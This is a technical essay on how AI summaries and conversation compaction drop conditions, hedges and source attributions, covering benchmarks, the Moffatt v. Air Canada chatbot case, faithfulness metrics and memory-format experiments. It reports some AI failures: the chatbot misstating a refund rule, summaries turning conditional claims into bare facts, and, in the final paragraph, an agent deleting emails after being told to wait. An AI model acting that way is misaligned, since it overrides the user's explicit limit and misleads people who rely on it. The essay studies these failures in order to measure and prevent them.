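The last row is the most relevant to advice. In most of the questions, the person's story already settles every condition, so a model can do well overall by listing none. When the story left a condition open, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 56% of the time but scored only 18.9 when the scoring included the conditions. Checking only the answers would make the advice look about three times as good as it was.

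*KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results. GPT-4o scored 81.8 on yes/no questions and 48.2 on conditional ones when its prompt included the text of the guidance, and 58.5 and 14.8 when it didn't. These scores aren't directly comparable with Lin's, because the two studies gave the models different text and scored them differently. GPT-4o is also an old model. The leading models of late 2026 may do much better, but nobody appears to have published results for them.

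Verma and colleagues' system converts each document into a network of short statements, such as "form – must be submitted within – 30 days", and gives the model the relevant statements along with passages of text. This raised GPT-4o's score on conditional questions to only 48.9, below the 52.0 that an earlier system reached.

One of the paper's examples shows how short statements can lead to a wrong inference. The system is supposed to infer from "the guardian needs consent from the parents" and "the parents can delegate consent to the Court of Protection" that the guardian can delegate consent to that court. This doesn't follow, because the power to delegate belongs to the parents, whose consent the guardian needs.

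Models also have trouble when they must state the conditions themselves. *CondAmbigQA* (2025) tested models on ambiguous questions, and all of them scored between 0.305 and 0.317 on identifying conditions. A model can also state a condition and then ignore it, which is a different failure from dropping it. When asked for the capital of France, Qwen2.5 correctly limited its answer to the current capital, but then added historical capitals without saying when each had that status.

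In all of these tests, the assistant gets a single question that includes all the facts of the person's situation. In a real conversation, those facts may be 20 turns apart, and the condition may already have been summarized.

### A refund that depended on when the customer applied

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. It added that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page with a different rule, under which the airline did not accept requests after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied well within the 90 days, but didn't get the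 reduced rate.

British Columbia's small-claims tribunal ruled for Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means causing someone a loss by carelessly giving them false or misleading information. A person making this claim has to prove five things, and the tribunal found all of them:

- The company owed the person a duty of care. Air Canada did, because Moffatt was its customer.
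- The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's reply conflicted with the airline's own page.
- The company was negligent. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- The person reasonably relied on the information. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the website was less accurate than another.
- The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

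Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 in total with interest and fees. (The decision seems to contain two addition errors. By its own itemized figures, the damages should have been $670.88.)

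The airline lost despite the link to the correct rule, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A company therefore takes a risk if its chatbot gives the short version of a rule and leaves the conditions on another page, at least if the two conflict.

The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never filed them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether they would have protected it. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it isn't clear from the decision whether the chatbot used AI.

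The chatbot also contradicted the airline's policy by writing "already travelled", rather than only omitting a condition. Suppose it had written only, "We offer reduced fares after a death in your immediate family." That sentence is true, but a customer might buy a full-price ticket and expect to claim the discount later. The customer could still bring a claim, because the tribunal's test covers misleading as well as false information. It would be harder to win, because the customer would have to show that it was reasonable to read a right to a later refund into a sentence that didn't mention one.

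Lawyers call a statement of this kind a half-truth, meaning that it is true but misleading because of what it leaves out. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*, a 2024 securities case, the US Supreme Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake and admits only to having had "dessert". If the child said nothing, that would be a pure omission. The court held that the securities rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

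In the insurance example, saying "the policy covers the damage" without mentioning the deadline resembles a half-truth, while a summary that never mentions coverage is a pure omission. The rules differ in other areas of law, some of which require people to disclose facts even if they have said nothing misleading.

### A lawyer's duty to check

Lawyers who use AI still have their ordinary duties to clients and courts. The American Bar Association explained how those duties apply in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Under the opinion, how thoroughly a lawyer must check the AI's output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and each state's rules bind the lawyers who practice there.

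In one of its examples, a lawyer has compared an AI tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. The lawyer then does not necessarily need to read every contract in a large set of long ones to verify the tool's summaries.

That is sensible for common errors but weak protection against rare ones. Suppose a tool drops an important exception from 2% of its summaries. The chance that a lawyer who checks 20 of them finds no such error is

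0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so two times out of three the tool would pass, and the next 500 summaries would contain about 10 with a missing exception. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the lawyer would need to check 149. A better use of the same time might be to pick contracts that are known to contain unusual exceptions and look for those.

A common precaution with AI-written legal work is to look up every citation. This catches invented cases, which won't be in a database, but misses real cases cited for a broader rule than they support. The lawyer has to read the case to notice that the court limited its ruling.

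### Diagnoses and instructions to patients

In medicine, the person who drops a qualification and the person who acts on the result are often different. Suppose a doctor says during a visit that a cough is "possibly pneumonia" and orders an X-ray, and an AI-written note records "pneumonia". The doctor may remember the doubt. A specialist who reads the note a month later can't, and may leave other causes unexamined because the question looks settled. (If the X-ray has since confirmed pneumonia, the note is right to drop "possibly".)

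Instructions to patients often depend on what happens after they get home. "Take a second tablet only if the pain hasn't eased after four hours" becomes a double dose if a summary shortens it to "take two tablets". "Restart the blood thinner on Friday unless the wound is still bleeding" becomes dangerous for a patient who is still bleeding if the summary leaves out the condition. No one writing the summary could know whether these conditions would be met.

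The X-ray rewrites described earlier suggest that AI-written notes could contain the first kind of error. But those experiments used single sentences from finished reports, while an AI-written note starts from a spoken conversation. A doctor is also supposed to review the note before it enters the record, so the number of errors that reach a patient depends on that review as well as on the model.

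Counting invented statements would miss many of these lost qualifications, because "pneumonia" did come up in the visit and the doctor did prescribe the tablets. A useful test would trace every suspected diagnosis and every conditional instruction from the visit into the note. It would also have to record which doubts the doctor had resolved by the end of the visit, or it would count correct updates as errors.

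### What readers do with a summary

Lost qualifications matter mainly if readers rely on AI summaries. An experiment at the University of California San Diego suggests that they do, at least when choosing household products. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) first measured how often models changed the overall tone of product reviews and news interviews when summarizing them. On average, 26.42% of summaries differed from the original text in whether their tone was positive, neutral or negative.

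In one experiment, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries chose the product about 84% of the time and were willing to pay 4.5% more than those who read the originals, who chose it 52% of the time.

Alessa and colleagues deliberately picked bad summaries. They told their peer reviewers that the original reviews were neutral or negative and that the model had wrongly made each summary positive. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a summary that called a headlamp bright and perfect for camping but left out the stiff headband, the awkward charging port and the two stars the reviewer had taken off.

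The experiment is therefore good evidence that people act on what a misleading summary tells them, and no evidence about the effect of a typical one. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, only about 4% of product-review summaries from each of four models became positive when the review wasn't. The most common change was in the other direction, from positive to neutral. If every one of those 4% had the full effect, the average rise in purchases would be

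0.04 × 32 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

before subtracting anything for the summaries that made good reviews sound worse. Even the 4% is shaky. The model that labeled the tone matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time, so its own mistakes could account for many of the apparent changes. The two models that the researchers added later changed the tone of more reviews (about 27%), but the breakdown by direction covers only the original four. All of them were small or old by 2026 standards.

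Coverage of the study has both understated and overstated the result. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says customers are "32% more likely to buy", as does the paper's abstract, but the difference between 52% and 84% is 32 percentage points, an increase of about 62%. ScienceBlog says that models tend to make reviews more positive, which is the opposite of what the breakdown in the paper's earlier version shows. Its main example is a Samsung tablet review whose summary supposedly played down the drawbacks. That summary says that the storage was insufficient and that the reviewer is returning the tablet, and the paper lists it as a shift from neutral to negative.

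The accounts also differ on what participants did. ScienceBlog reports that they chose between two manufacturers' products, one with a summary that made it look better and one whose review kept its original tone. If so, the 52% is close to an even split between two similar products, and neither figure measures how many people would buy a headlamp if they could also choose to buy nothing.

One peer reviewer objected that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison, so it can't show that models distort reviews more than people do. Alessa and colleagues accepted this but answered that companies use models at a scale where human summaries aren't an option. That is a fair reply for a shop deciding whether to publish AI summaries, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot over a friend who has read the same reviews.

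The study also measured overall tone, which can change for reasons other than a lost qualification. A summary can become more positive by omitting "the battery died after a month" or by shortening "excellent for the price" to "excellent", but only the second strictly loses a qualification. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to remove one qualification at a time and see which removals change what people buy.

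### When there are too many caveats

Keeping every qualification also has drawbacks. An answer with ten caveats takes longer to read, and most of them won't apply to the person who asked. If a reader follows up on only two of the ten, chosen more or less at random, the one that matters has a 20% chance of being among them. If the answer listed only that caveat and one other, the reader would follow up on both. Hospitals have a similar problem called alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many warnings start to dismiss them.

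Models sometimes list unnecessary conditions. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a woman asks how much childbirth benefit she can get. The rules require that her partner either be the child's biological father or have lived with her for at least three years. She has already said that he is the father, so asking how long they have lived together would waste her time. GPT-3.5 listed an average of 1.67 missing conditions per conditional answer when it worked through the conditions and their logic in a single pass, compared with 1.27 when it worked in steps and a program handled the logic. Its score for answers with conditions was also lower with the single pass, at 35.9 compared with 52.9.

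Listing fewer conditions in every answer wouldn't solve the problem either. One method in the same study, which rewrites the question as computer code, scored 87.9 on identifying conditions when a question involved at most one, but only 4.0 when it involved three or more. Given those scores, it probably lists very few conditions, which is right for simple questions but useless for complicated ones. Lin and colleagues' step-by-step method scored 84.5 and 31.6, slightly lower on the simple questions but much higher on the complicated ones.

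Blanket caveats can also make correct information less useful, as the "unverified" labels did in Kwon's access-control tests. A homeowner who hears "check with your insurer" after every sentence may conclude that asking was pointless.

This evidence is indirect. It shows that models add unnecessary conditions and that blanket warnings can make other models too cautious, but not that a person reading a long list of caveats overlooks the important one. Adding a third group to the product-review experiment, with summaries that kept every drawback in the original, could have tested this.

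Some conditions deserve more space than others. The value of stating a condition is roughly the chance that it fails for this user, multiplied by what the user would lose by not knowing about it. If a condition fails for one user in a thousand and $50 is at stake, stating it is worth five cents, and it can go in a footnote or be left out. If it fails for one user in ten and a $9,000 roof is at stake, stating it is worth $900, and it belongs in the same sentence as the claim.

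The chance that a condition isn't met changes as the user supplies facts, so the caveats an assistant should include change too. Before the homeowner gives a date, the 30-day limit is the most useful part of the answer. Once the homeowner says it is day 10, repeating the limit is almost useless and may distract from the caveat "for the main house only", which is especially important if the homeowner has just mentioned the garage.

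## How tests catch or miss a lost condition

A standard measure of faithfulness can undercount how often an assistant's summaries lose conditions. It checks whether a summary makes only claims that its source supports. It may compare sentences directly, split the summary into single claims and verify each one, or ask a model judge for a verdict. Any of these methods can pass "The policy covers the damage" as a faithful summary of turn 3, even though it omits the 30-day limit.

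### Checking whether one sentence entails another

A strict entailment check catches the homeowner's problem because the claim in turn 20 doesn't follow from turn 3. But a trained model has to run the check, and it may rely on the topic and shared words and ignore the "if".

*Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2024) tested language models on sentence pairs such as "I was so happy that I cried" and "I was happy that I cried". The first doesn't entail the second, because the speaker wasn't happy about crying. The models got fewer than 10% of such pairs right, but 90% of similar-looking pairs in which the second sentence does follow. They tended to answer "entailment" when the words matched, a bias researchers had earlier found in an older model, BERT. "The policy covers the damage" uses only words from turn 3, so a model with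 this bias would accept it and miss the lost condition. The tested models are old, and today's error rate is probably lower. *Let's CONFER* (2025) tested entailment models and four language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on "if" sentences and found that they struggled with the more complex ones.

A test's result also depends on the checker. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) labeled 80 claims by hand according to whether the source entailed them. The output of a ready-made entailment model differed from 32 of the labels in one configuration and 12 in another, while the output of GPT-4o with a purpose-written prompt differed from 5.

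### Splitting a summary into single claims

A long summary can contain both true and false claims, so many measures split it first. One model breaks the summary into short "atomic facts", and another checks each fact against the source. The score is

faithfulness = supported facts ÷ all facts in the summary

Splitting a summary into separate facts can itself remove a condition. A careful summary might say, "If the damage was reported within 30 days, the policy covers it." A splitter might turn this into "The policy covers the damage" and "Coverage depends on a report within 30 days". The first fact is now unconditional. A lenient checker passes both facts, so the careful summary scores 2 out of 2. A careless summary, "The policy covers the damage", yields only the first fact and scores 1 out of 1, so both summaries get full marks. A strict checker fails the first fact and gives the careful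 summary only 1 out of 2, because of an error the splitter made. *CLATTER* (2025) counts a claim as supported only if all its components are, so under that rule the careful summary would then fail outright.

Some rules for splitting text into claims make losing a condition more likely. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses grammatical signs, including adverbial clauses, to detect claims that still need splitting. Because "if" clauses are adverbial, the rule appears to target sentences that should stay whole. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses more careful instructions, which tell the model to list attributions and "if X, then Y" relations before splitting and require each claim to mean the same alone as it did in context.

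*TriQua* keeps a base claim and attaches its qualifications as separate labels. From "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", it extracts the population figure and labels it with the year and the exclusion. A text with the wrong year therefore still gets partial credit. However, the score counts only the qualifications that a text contains, so a summary that omits the exclusion is not penalized unless the checker rejects the unqualified claim.

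It may be better not to split short claims. When the largest Qwen model tested in *TriQua* checked short claims against supplied evidence, it scored 86.2 on F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) without splitting, 85.9 with *TriQua*'s method and 81.1 with one that used bare three-part facts.

Splitters rarely contradict their source. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found that they used their own knowledge to "correct" only 0.2 to 0.5% of claims, unless the instructions invited corrections. But a splitter can still strip a condition by following its instructions to make each fact as small as possible.

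Missing context can also make true claims look false. In *DnDScore* (2024), restoring context to split claims changed 19% of the verdicts, mostly from false to true. Nearly half of those changes involved replacing a pronoun with a name, so the result is mainly about unclear references. It still shows that a strict checker will report errors that aren't in the summary when claims are badly split.

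### What a score of 95% leaves out

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. They had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations, including customer service calls, medical visits and meetings. Seventeen of the models scored between 95.0% and 96.4% on faithfulness, and the lowest scored 91.0%.

The 50,400 summaries contained about 1.1 million facts, or roughly 22 each, and one unsupported fact in 22 gives a score of 95.5%. A typical summary from even a good model therefore contained about one claim that the conversation didn't support. An unsupported claim about a drug dose lowers the score no more than one about a greeting.

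Omissions don't lower the score. In one example, a doctor's plan includes "Counseling on potential salt restriction if kidney issues confirmed". The splitter produced one fact about the counseling and another about the condition. If the summary had left out the last four words, the second fact would have disappeared, and the first would probably still have passed. Assuming the conversation supports every other fact, the score would have been 55 out of 55 instead of 56 out of 56.

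The same example shows a splitter strengthening a claim. According to the summary, a scan shows "findings concerning for glomerulonephritis", a kidney disease, "possibly post-streptococcal". One of the facts the splitter extracted is "The glomerulonephritis is possibly post-streptococcal", which presents the disease as certain and only its cause as uncertain. The splitter did preserve other conditions, such as a follow-up by phone if the lab results are normal.

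Zhou and colleagues measure omissions separately, as completeness, and those scores are much lower, from 42% to 82%. They checked each summary against a list of key facts drawn up by Gemini 3 Pro, and people decided the doubtful cases. A lost condition lowers completeness only if it is on the list, and then it counts the same as any other missing fact. For example, the published list for one meeting includes a designer's drawing of a dolphin, so leaving that out would lower the score as much as leaving out a listed condition.

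The checker's instructions don't mention hedges or conditions. A fact passes if the conversation states it or the checker can infer it. The judge's instructions in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) do require a summary to keep a claim's "epistemic strength intact", but the faults they give as examples are weakened claims, not strengthened ones.

The checker also misses some of the errors it is supposed to catch. On 2,625 facts that people had labeled, the best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.871, which is the average of the share of supported facts it passed and the share of unsupported facts it rejected. In the full study it rejected only about 5% of all facts, so it can't have rejected much more than 5% of the supported ones. If that limit also held for the labeled facts, it must have passed at least a fifth of the unsupported ones to average 0.871.

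Faithfulness scores can penalize caution, too. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied RAGAS, a widely used faithfulness measure, to 20 answers to questions that the supplied documents only partly covered. RAGAS gave none of them a perfect score, including the five that a human considered clean, because it counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. An assistant that told the homeowner "You haven't said when you reported the damage" could lose points for the same reason.

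### What model judges overlook

A judge that sees only the turn-20 answer can't tell that it dropped a condition from turn 3. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges with and without the source text. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without it, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. On news summaries, showing the judge a correct reference summary instead of the article didn't help. A judge looking for a lost condition therefore needs to see turn 3 itself.

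Having the source conversation is not always enough to catch a lost condition. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had people mark errors in 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B had written of conversations with AI assistants. None of their ten error types is specifically about a lost hedge or condition, but some overlap with it. One of these, "viewpoint distortion", is a loss of attribution, in which the summary presents something a speaker said as fact. It occurred in 20.8% of the summaries, often near the start, where a user had explained why they were asking. Ramnath and colleagues consider it acceptable in casual chat but a problem when, for example, a bank summarizes a customer's call.

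"Changed meaning" covers exaggeration and questions rewritten as statements, so it would include some lost hedges. An omitted condition would count as "missed conversation", which applies to any missing detail, however minor. That error occurred in 73.4% of summaries, and Ramnath and colleagues themselves call the standard unrealistic. At least one whole turn, usually in the middle of the conversation, was skipped in 29.7% of summaries, many of them presumably the same ones.

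In all, 70.3% of the summaries contained at least one invented or distorted claim. This is more compatible with a faithfulness score of 95% than it looks. If each of 22 facts had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the share of summaries with at least one error would be

1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68

The comparison is loose, since Ramnath's summaries were short and came from a model that Zhou and colleagues didn't test.

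Four model judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then looked for the same errors. On changed meaning, their balanced accuracy was 48 to 55%, about the same as guessing. On viewpoint distortion, GPT-5 reached 78% and the others 52 to 57%. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that models accept changes in meaning that people would mark as errors. Verifiers can also omit qualifications from their own explanations. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), a study of how models check medical answers, classes the verdict "Factually correct according to the evidence" as overconfident because it leaves out qualifiers that were in the evidence.

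### Looking for the missing words

Kwon's FACTWASH detector compares a stored note with its source using fixed rules, without using a model to judge the note. It matches each sentence of the note to the source sentence that shares the most content words with it. Five checks then look for a lost "if", hedge, attribution, date or negation. Two more look for conclusions stored without the figures behind them and for totals that no longer add up. The detector rejects a note if the loss would make the claim impossible to check later, and requests a rewrite if the loss can be fixed. If it can't match a note to any source sentence, it labels the note uncheckable instead of passing it.

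Kwon tested how well the word lists recognize each kind of wording in sentences that other researchers had labeled. Precision is the share of the detector's finds that were real, and recall is the share of real cases that it found:

| Wording | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Conditions | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 |

A list of the explicit ways to say "not" in English can be almost complete because there are few of them, but there is no fixed set of ways to express doubt or name a source. Adding terms from half of the labeled documents raised recall on the other half from 0.47 to 0.66 for hedges, but only from 0.42 to 0.49 for attributions. The detector still misses phrases such as "scuttlebutt" and "my sense is". In another test, Kwon added 40 terms to catch a set of unusual phrasings, and recall on that set rose from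 25% to 92%. Recall on a new set of the same kind was 14%, and three more rounds of additions raised it only to 29%.

Conditions are hard to detect because the words that mark them can be ambiguous. "If" can mean "whether", as in "we tested if the roof leaked", and "assuming" can be an ordinary verb, as in "assuming command". Kwon improved precision by narrowing the list of terms, but no new terms were good enough to add.

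A model can detect some hedges and attributions that a word list misses. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked sentences one at a time, its recall was 17 points higher than the word list's for hedges and 15 points higher for attributions, with about the same precision.

Models did worse when asked the broader question of whether a note would mislead a later reader. On 44 real notes, Haiku found 30% of the misleading ones and Claude Sonnet 5 found 50%, while the detector found 95%. The models often passed a note because its "core fact" had survived. The detector's score is probably inflated, because the notes appear to come from the set Kwon used to choose its matching threshold. On notes written with unusual phrasings, Haiku scored 92% and the detector scored 58%.

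The detector doesn't check for broader claims, such as "Alice can access the test server" becoming "Alice has server access", because a rule that flagged any dropped modifier fired on 86 of 89 harmless notes. Detecting the loss of "for the main house only" is difficult for the same reason. Searching for a missing "if" also doesn't show whether the user has since met the condition.

### Mistakes in the scoring

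*Explicit, Not Longer* compares two ways of recording a hedged claim before a model shortens the notes, and it describes several errors in its own scoring. A model read each shortened note and reported in JSON, a strict data format, whether the claim appeared with its qualification, as a bare fact, or not at all. When a note contained two signs of doubt, the model listed both in a way that broke the format, and the scoring program counted the missing verdict as a lost qualification.

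The scorer had discarded the clearest positive results. The error affected only 6% of the trials, but it affected one way of writing the notes more than the other. Correcting it reduced the measured difference between the two from 9.3 percentage points to 4.0. Kwon's program now saves every raw reply and counts those it has trouble reading, which would expose a similar error.

The choice of claims caused a second mistake. A test with ten claims, all about office work, wrongly suggested that the effect existed in some Claude models and was absent in others. In that test, the difference was 3.7 points for each of two Claude models, too small to distinguish from zero. With 60 claims from seven areas, the difference was 15.8 points for one and 15.3 for the other. Running the same ten claims more often wouldn't have helped, because it would mainly have given a more precise result for those ten.

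An even earlier version found no difference because the model hadn't shortened the notes, which grew from an average of 60 characters to 90. In a pilot, a scorer that counted particular hedge words recorded a loss when "unconfirmed" became "pending confirmation".

### A test with matched questions

A better test would score the assistant's later actions as well as the words in its summary. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest a similar standard for split claims, where missing context matters only if including it would change the verdict.

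The test could start with 100 conditional claims from different fields, such as insurance, leases and medication. Each claim appears early in a conversation, which a model then summarizes. Only after that does the user ask for advice, in one of three versions:

| Condition | What the user adds | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Met | "I reported it on day 10" | Probably covered, for the main house |
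| Unmet | "I reported it on day 45" | Probably not covered |
| Unknown | Nothing | It depends on when you reported it |

An assistant that has lost the condition will answer "covered" in every version and be right only in the first, while one that always answers "it depends" will be right only in the last.

In a control version, the user says "day 10" before the model writes the summary, which settles the condition, so the summary may omit it. A few claims like the one about pizza in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, where the "if" restricts nothing, would be another check for false alarms. As a baseline, the same assistant answers every question with the full conversation and no summary. The effective-retention score for compaction uses a similar comparison.

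The scorer first records whether each summary keeps the condition, strengthens the claim by dropping it, or omits the claim. The scorer separately records whether the assistant's advice would lead to a wrong action, such as signing a repair contract believing that the insurer will pay. If a model does the scoring, its input should include the original claim, and a second judge should repeat the scoring. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the result of a comparison between two models changed when a stronger judge replaced the first.

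All the following numbers are invented. Suppose that 60 of the 100 summaries keep the condition, 25 strengthen the claim and 15 omit it, and that the assistant gives this much wrong advice per 100 questions:

| Condition | Full conversation | After the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 4 | 5 |
| Unmet | 8 | 30 |
| Unknown | 20 | 42 |
| Discharged before the summary | 4 | 5 |

If the test had asked only the "met" questions, summarizing would have looked harmless. Without the baseline, readers would blame summarizing for all 42 errors in the "unknown" row, although the assistant made 20 with the full conversation in view.

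Suppose that, of the 30 errors in the "unmet" row, 5 came from the 60 summaries that kept the condition, 22 from the 25 that strengthened the claim and 3 from the 15 that omitted it. The error rates are 8%, 88% and 20%. The 8% rate matches the baseline, so strengthening accounts for most of the added errors. A combined count of 40 lost conditions would hide the difference between strengthening and omission.

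The 25 strengthened claims would barely lower a standard faithfulness score. With 22 facts in each of the 100 summaries and no other errors, the score would be (2,200 − 25) ÷ 2,200, or 98.9%, even if the checker caught all 25.

The discharged control, in which the condition no longer applies, shows how often a search for missing words mistakes a correct update for a loss. If 70 of the control's summaries correctly drop the "if" and the search flags all 70, those flags are all false positives.

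The invented numbers also show why ten claims are too few. Suppose that in the "unmet" row, 24 claims led to wrong advice only after the summary and 2 only with the full conversation. If summarizing made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 100,000 tests. With ten claims in the same proportions, the split would be about 2 to 0. Chance alone would produce a 2-to-0 split, in one direction or the other, half the time.

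Hedges need a different kind of question. A test can check whether the assistant remembers a deadline by giving it a later date, but no similar fact would show whether it remembers the word "probably." One approach, suggested by Kwon's access-control test, is to give the assistant a decision that would be justified only if the claim were certain and count how often it goes ahead without checking.

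## Storing a claim together with its conditions

In most of the losses described so far, the qualification was part of a sentence that a model later rewrote. A memory system can instead store the qualification separately from the claim. It can give the source and the degree of certainty their own labelled fields, keep the user's standing instructions in a list outside the summary, or record which facts each conclusion depends on. A model must still identify the qualification before any of these designs can store it.

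### Labels instead of brackets

*Explicit, Not Longer* tests whether a hedge is more likely to survive shortening in its own labelled field than in brackets after the claim. Kwon wrote 60 claims on subjects from medicine to scheduling and recorded each both ways. In the insurance example, the bracketed version would be "The policy covers the damage (per the broker; unconfirmed)". The labelled version would have three lines: "The policy covers the damage", "SOURCE: the broker" and "CERTAINTY: unconfirmed". Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 then shortened each note, together with seven unrelated ones, to a total of 25 words, or 12 in a harsher version. The same model judged the result without being told which format the note had used.

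With Haiku, the qualification survived 30.3% of the time in labelled notes and 14.4% in bracketed ones. With Sonnet, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. The difference appeared across many claims, so a few lucky wordings don't explain it. Of the 60 claims, labels did better than brackets on 37 and worse on 2 with Haiku, and better on 30 and worse on 8 with Sonnet. The rest were ties.

These rates count a claim that disappears entirely as a loss. Haiku's 360 trials with each format divide as follows:

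| What happened to the claim | Labelled | Bracketed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with its qualification | 109 | 52 |
| Kept as a bare fact | 52 | 80 |
| Left out | 199 | 228 |

Among the claims that survived, 68% of the labelled ones kept their qualification, compared with 39% of the bracketed ones. Haiku still turned one in seven labelled claims into a bare fact. Sonnet did this to under a tenth of the labelled claims and about a quarter of the bracketed ones.

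Kwon had written most of these claims after a smaller set showed no clear effect, which could have biased the choice of claims. Kwon therefore wrote 60 more and, before running them, published a prediction that labels would outperform brackets by 8 to 25 points on Haiku. The difference was 15.6 points, with 38 claims favoring labels and 1 favoring brackets. The effect is therefore unlikely to have come from picking convenient examples, although Kwon wrote both sets.

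Putting a lost hedge back into the sentence seems to help much less. In a ten-session pilot, a program checked each note and asked the model to restore what it had dropped. The model rewrote eight of the notes, usually by adding a phrase such as "(per informal report)", but the next round of shortening removed the additions. None of the ten final results changed.

### Which part of the format helps

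The labelled version differs from the bracketed one in several ways, so Kwon tested four more formats that changed fewer things at a time. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the qualification was kept.

| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the source and certainty onto their own lines | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Then label those lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
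| Take the source and certainty out of brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Then write them as full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Make the bracketed note longer with irrelevant text | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels helped both models, but extra length helped neither. The 10.3-point drop for Sonnet may not be real, because scoring with word lists instead of a model showed an increase. Full sentences made a large difference for Haiku and almost none for Sonnet, so developers would have to test the wording on the model they use.

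Labels aren't the only good format. When the steps are added up, plain sentences such as "This came from the broker. It is unconfirmed." improved on brackets by about 19 points for Haiku and 13 for Sonnet, compared with 16 and 15 for labels. Kwon could not detect a difference between the two formats. The advantage of labels is that a program can check them. If the source text contains a hedge, the CERTAINTY field must not read "asserted", and if the source names a speaker, the SOURCE field must not be empty. But the program finds hedges using word lists, which miss many of them, and it can't tell when a field contains the wrong name.

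The labelled format did poorly when sources disagreed. In one of Kwon's claims, the sales team says that the Helsinki office owns a client relationship, while the account plan lists Berlin as the owner. The format has only one SOURCE line, so both versions must be compressed into a phrase there, much like the bracketed text that the labels were meant to replace. Sources conflicted in three of the six claims on which labels did worst. Across all seven claims with conflicting sources, labels gave Sonnet practically no benefit. A format with room for several sources might fix this, but Kwon has not tested one.

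The experiment covers only two models, both from Anthropic, and only very tight word limits. With more room the effect was small. The judge was also an Anthropic model. Kwon checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 43, but that sample is too small to rule out a sizable bias.

More importantly for the homeowner, the labelled format has no field for a condition. It has fields for who made a claim, how certain it is and when it held, but the 30-day limit would have to go inside the claim, where a model can still cut it. An "ONLY IF" line is the obvious addition, and it might survive as well as the other fields, but the results for hedges and sources don't show that it would.

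### A register of standing instructions

*Lost in Context Compaction* applies a similar idea to side constraints. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and looks for instructions meant to last. It adds a one-sentence version of each one to a register, together with the user's words that support it. When the conversation is compacted, the program attaches the register to the summary, so the model that writes the summary cannot drop or reword it.

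The small model has to distinguish a standing instruction from an ordinary request. Its prompt has it imagine the user asking about something unrelated several turns later, and record the instruction only if it would clearly still apply. It also receives the assistant's previous message, to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the existing register, to avoid recording the same thing twice.

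| | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints in the register | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| Compliance with the summary alone | 54.4% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Compliance with summary and register | 96.2% | 96.3% | 93.4% |

In the chats, changing the summary prompt had kept at most 37.6%. The register takes little computing time. Processing a whole chat of about 257 user messages took at most 13 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds per message. A research session with a single user message took 0.03 seconds.

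The small model most often missed limits on what the assistant may do, such as "don't act until I tell you to." It caught 88.2% of these limits on average and 82.7% in the chats, compared with 97.1% of preferences such as metric units. The published scores measure only how many real constraints the model catches, not how often it stores a one-time request as a permanent rule.

Putting a constraint in the register also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will obey it. The compliance figures come from multiple-choice questions asked right after the register. In the longer inbox experiment, an agent sometimes deleted emails even when it had just been reminded to wait.

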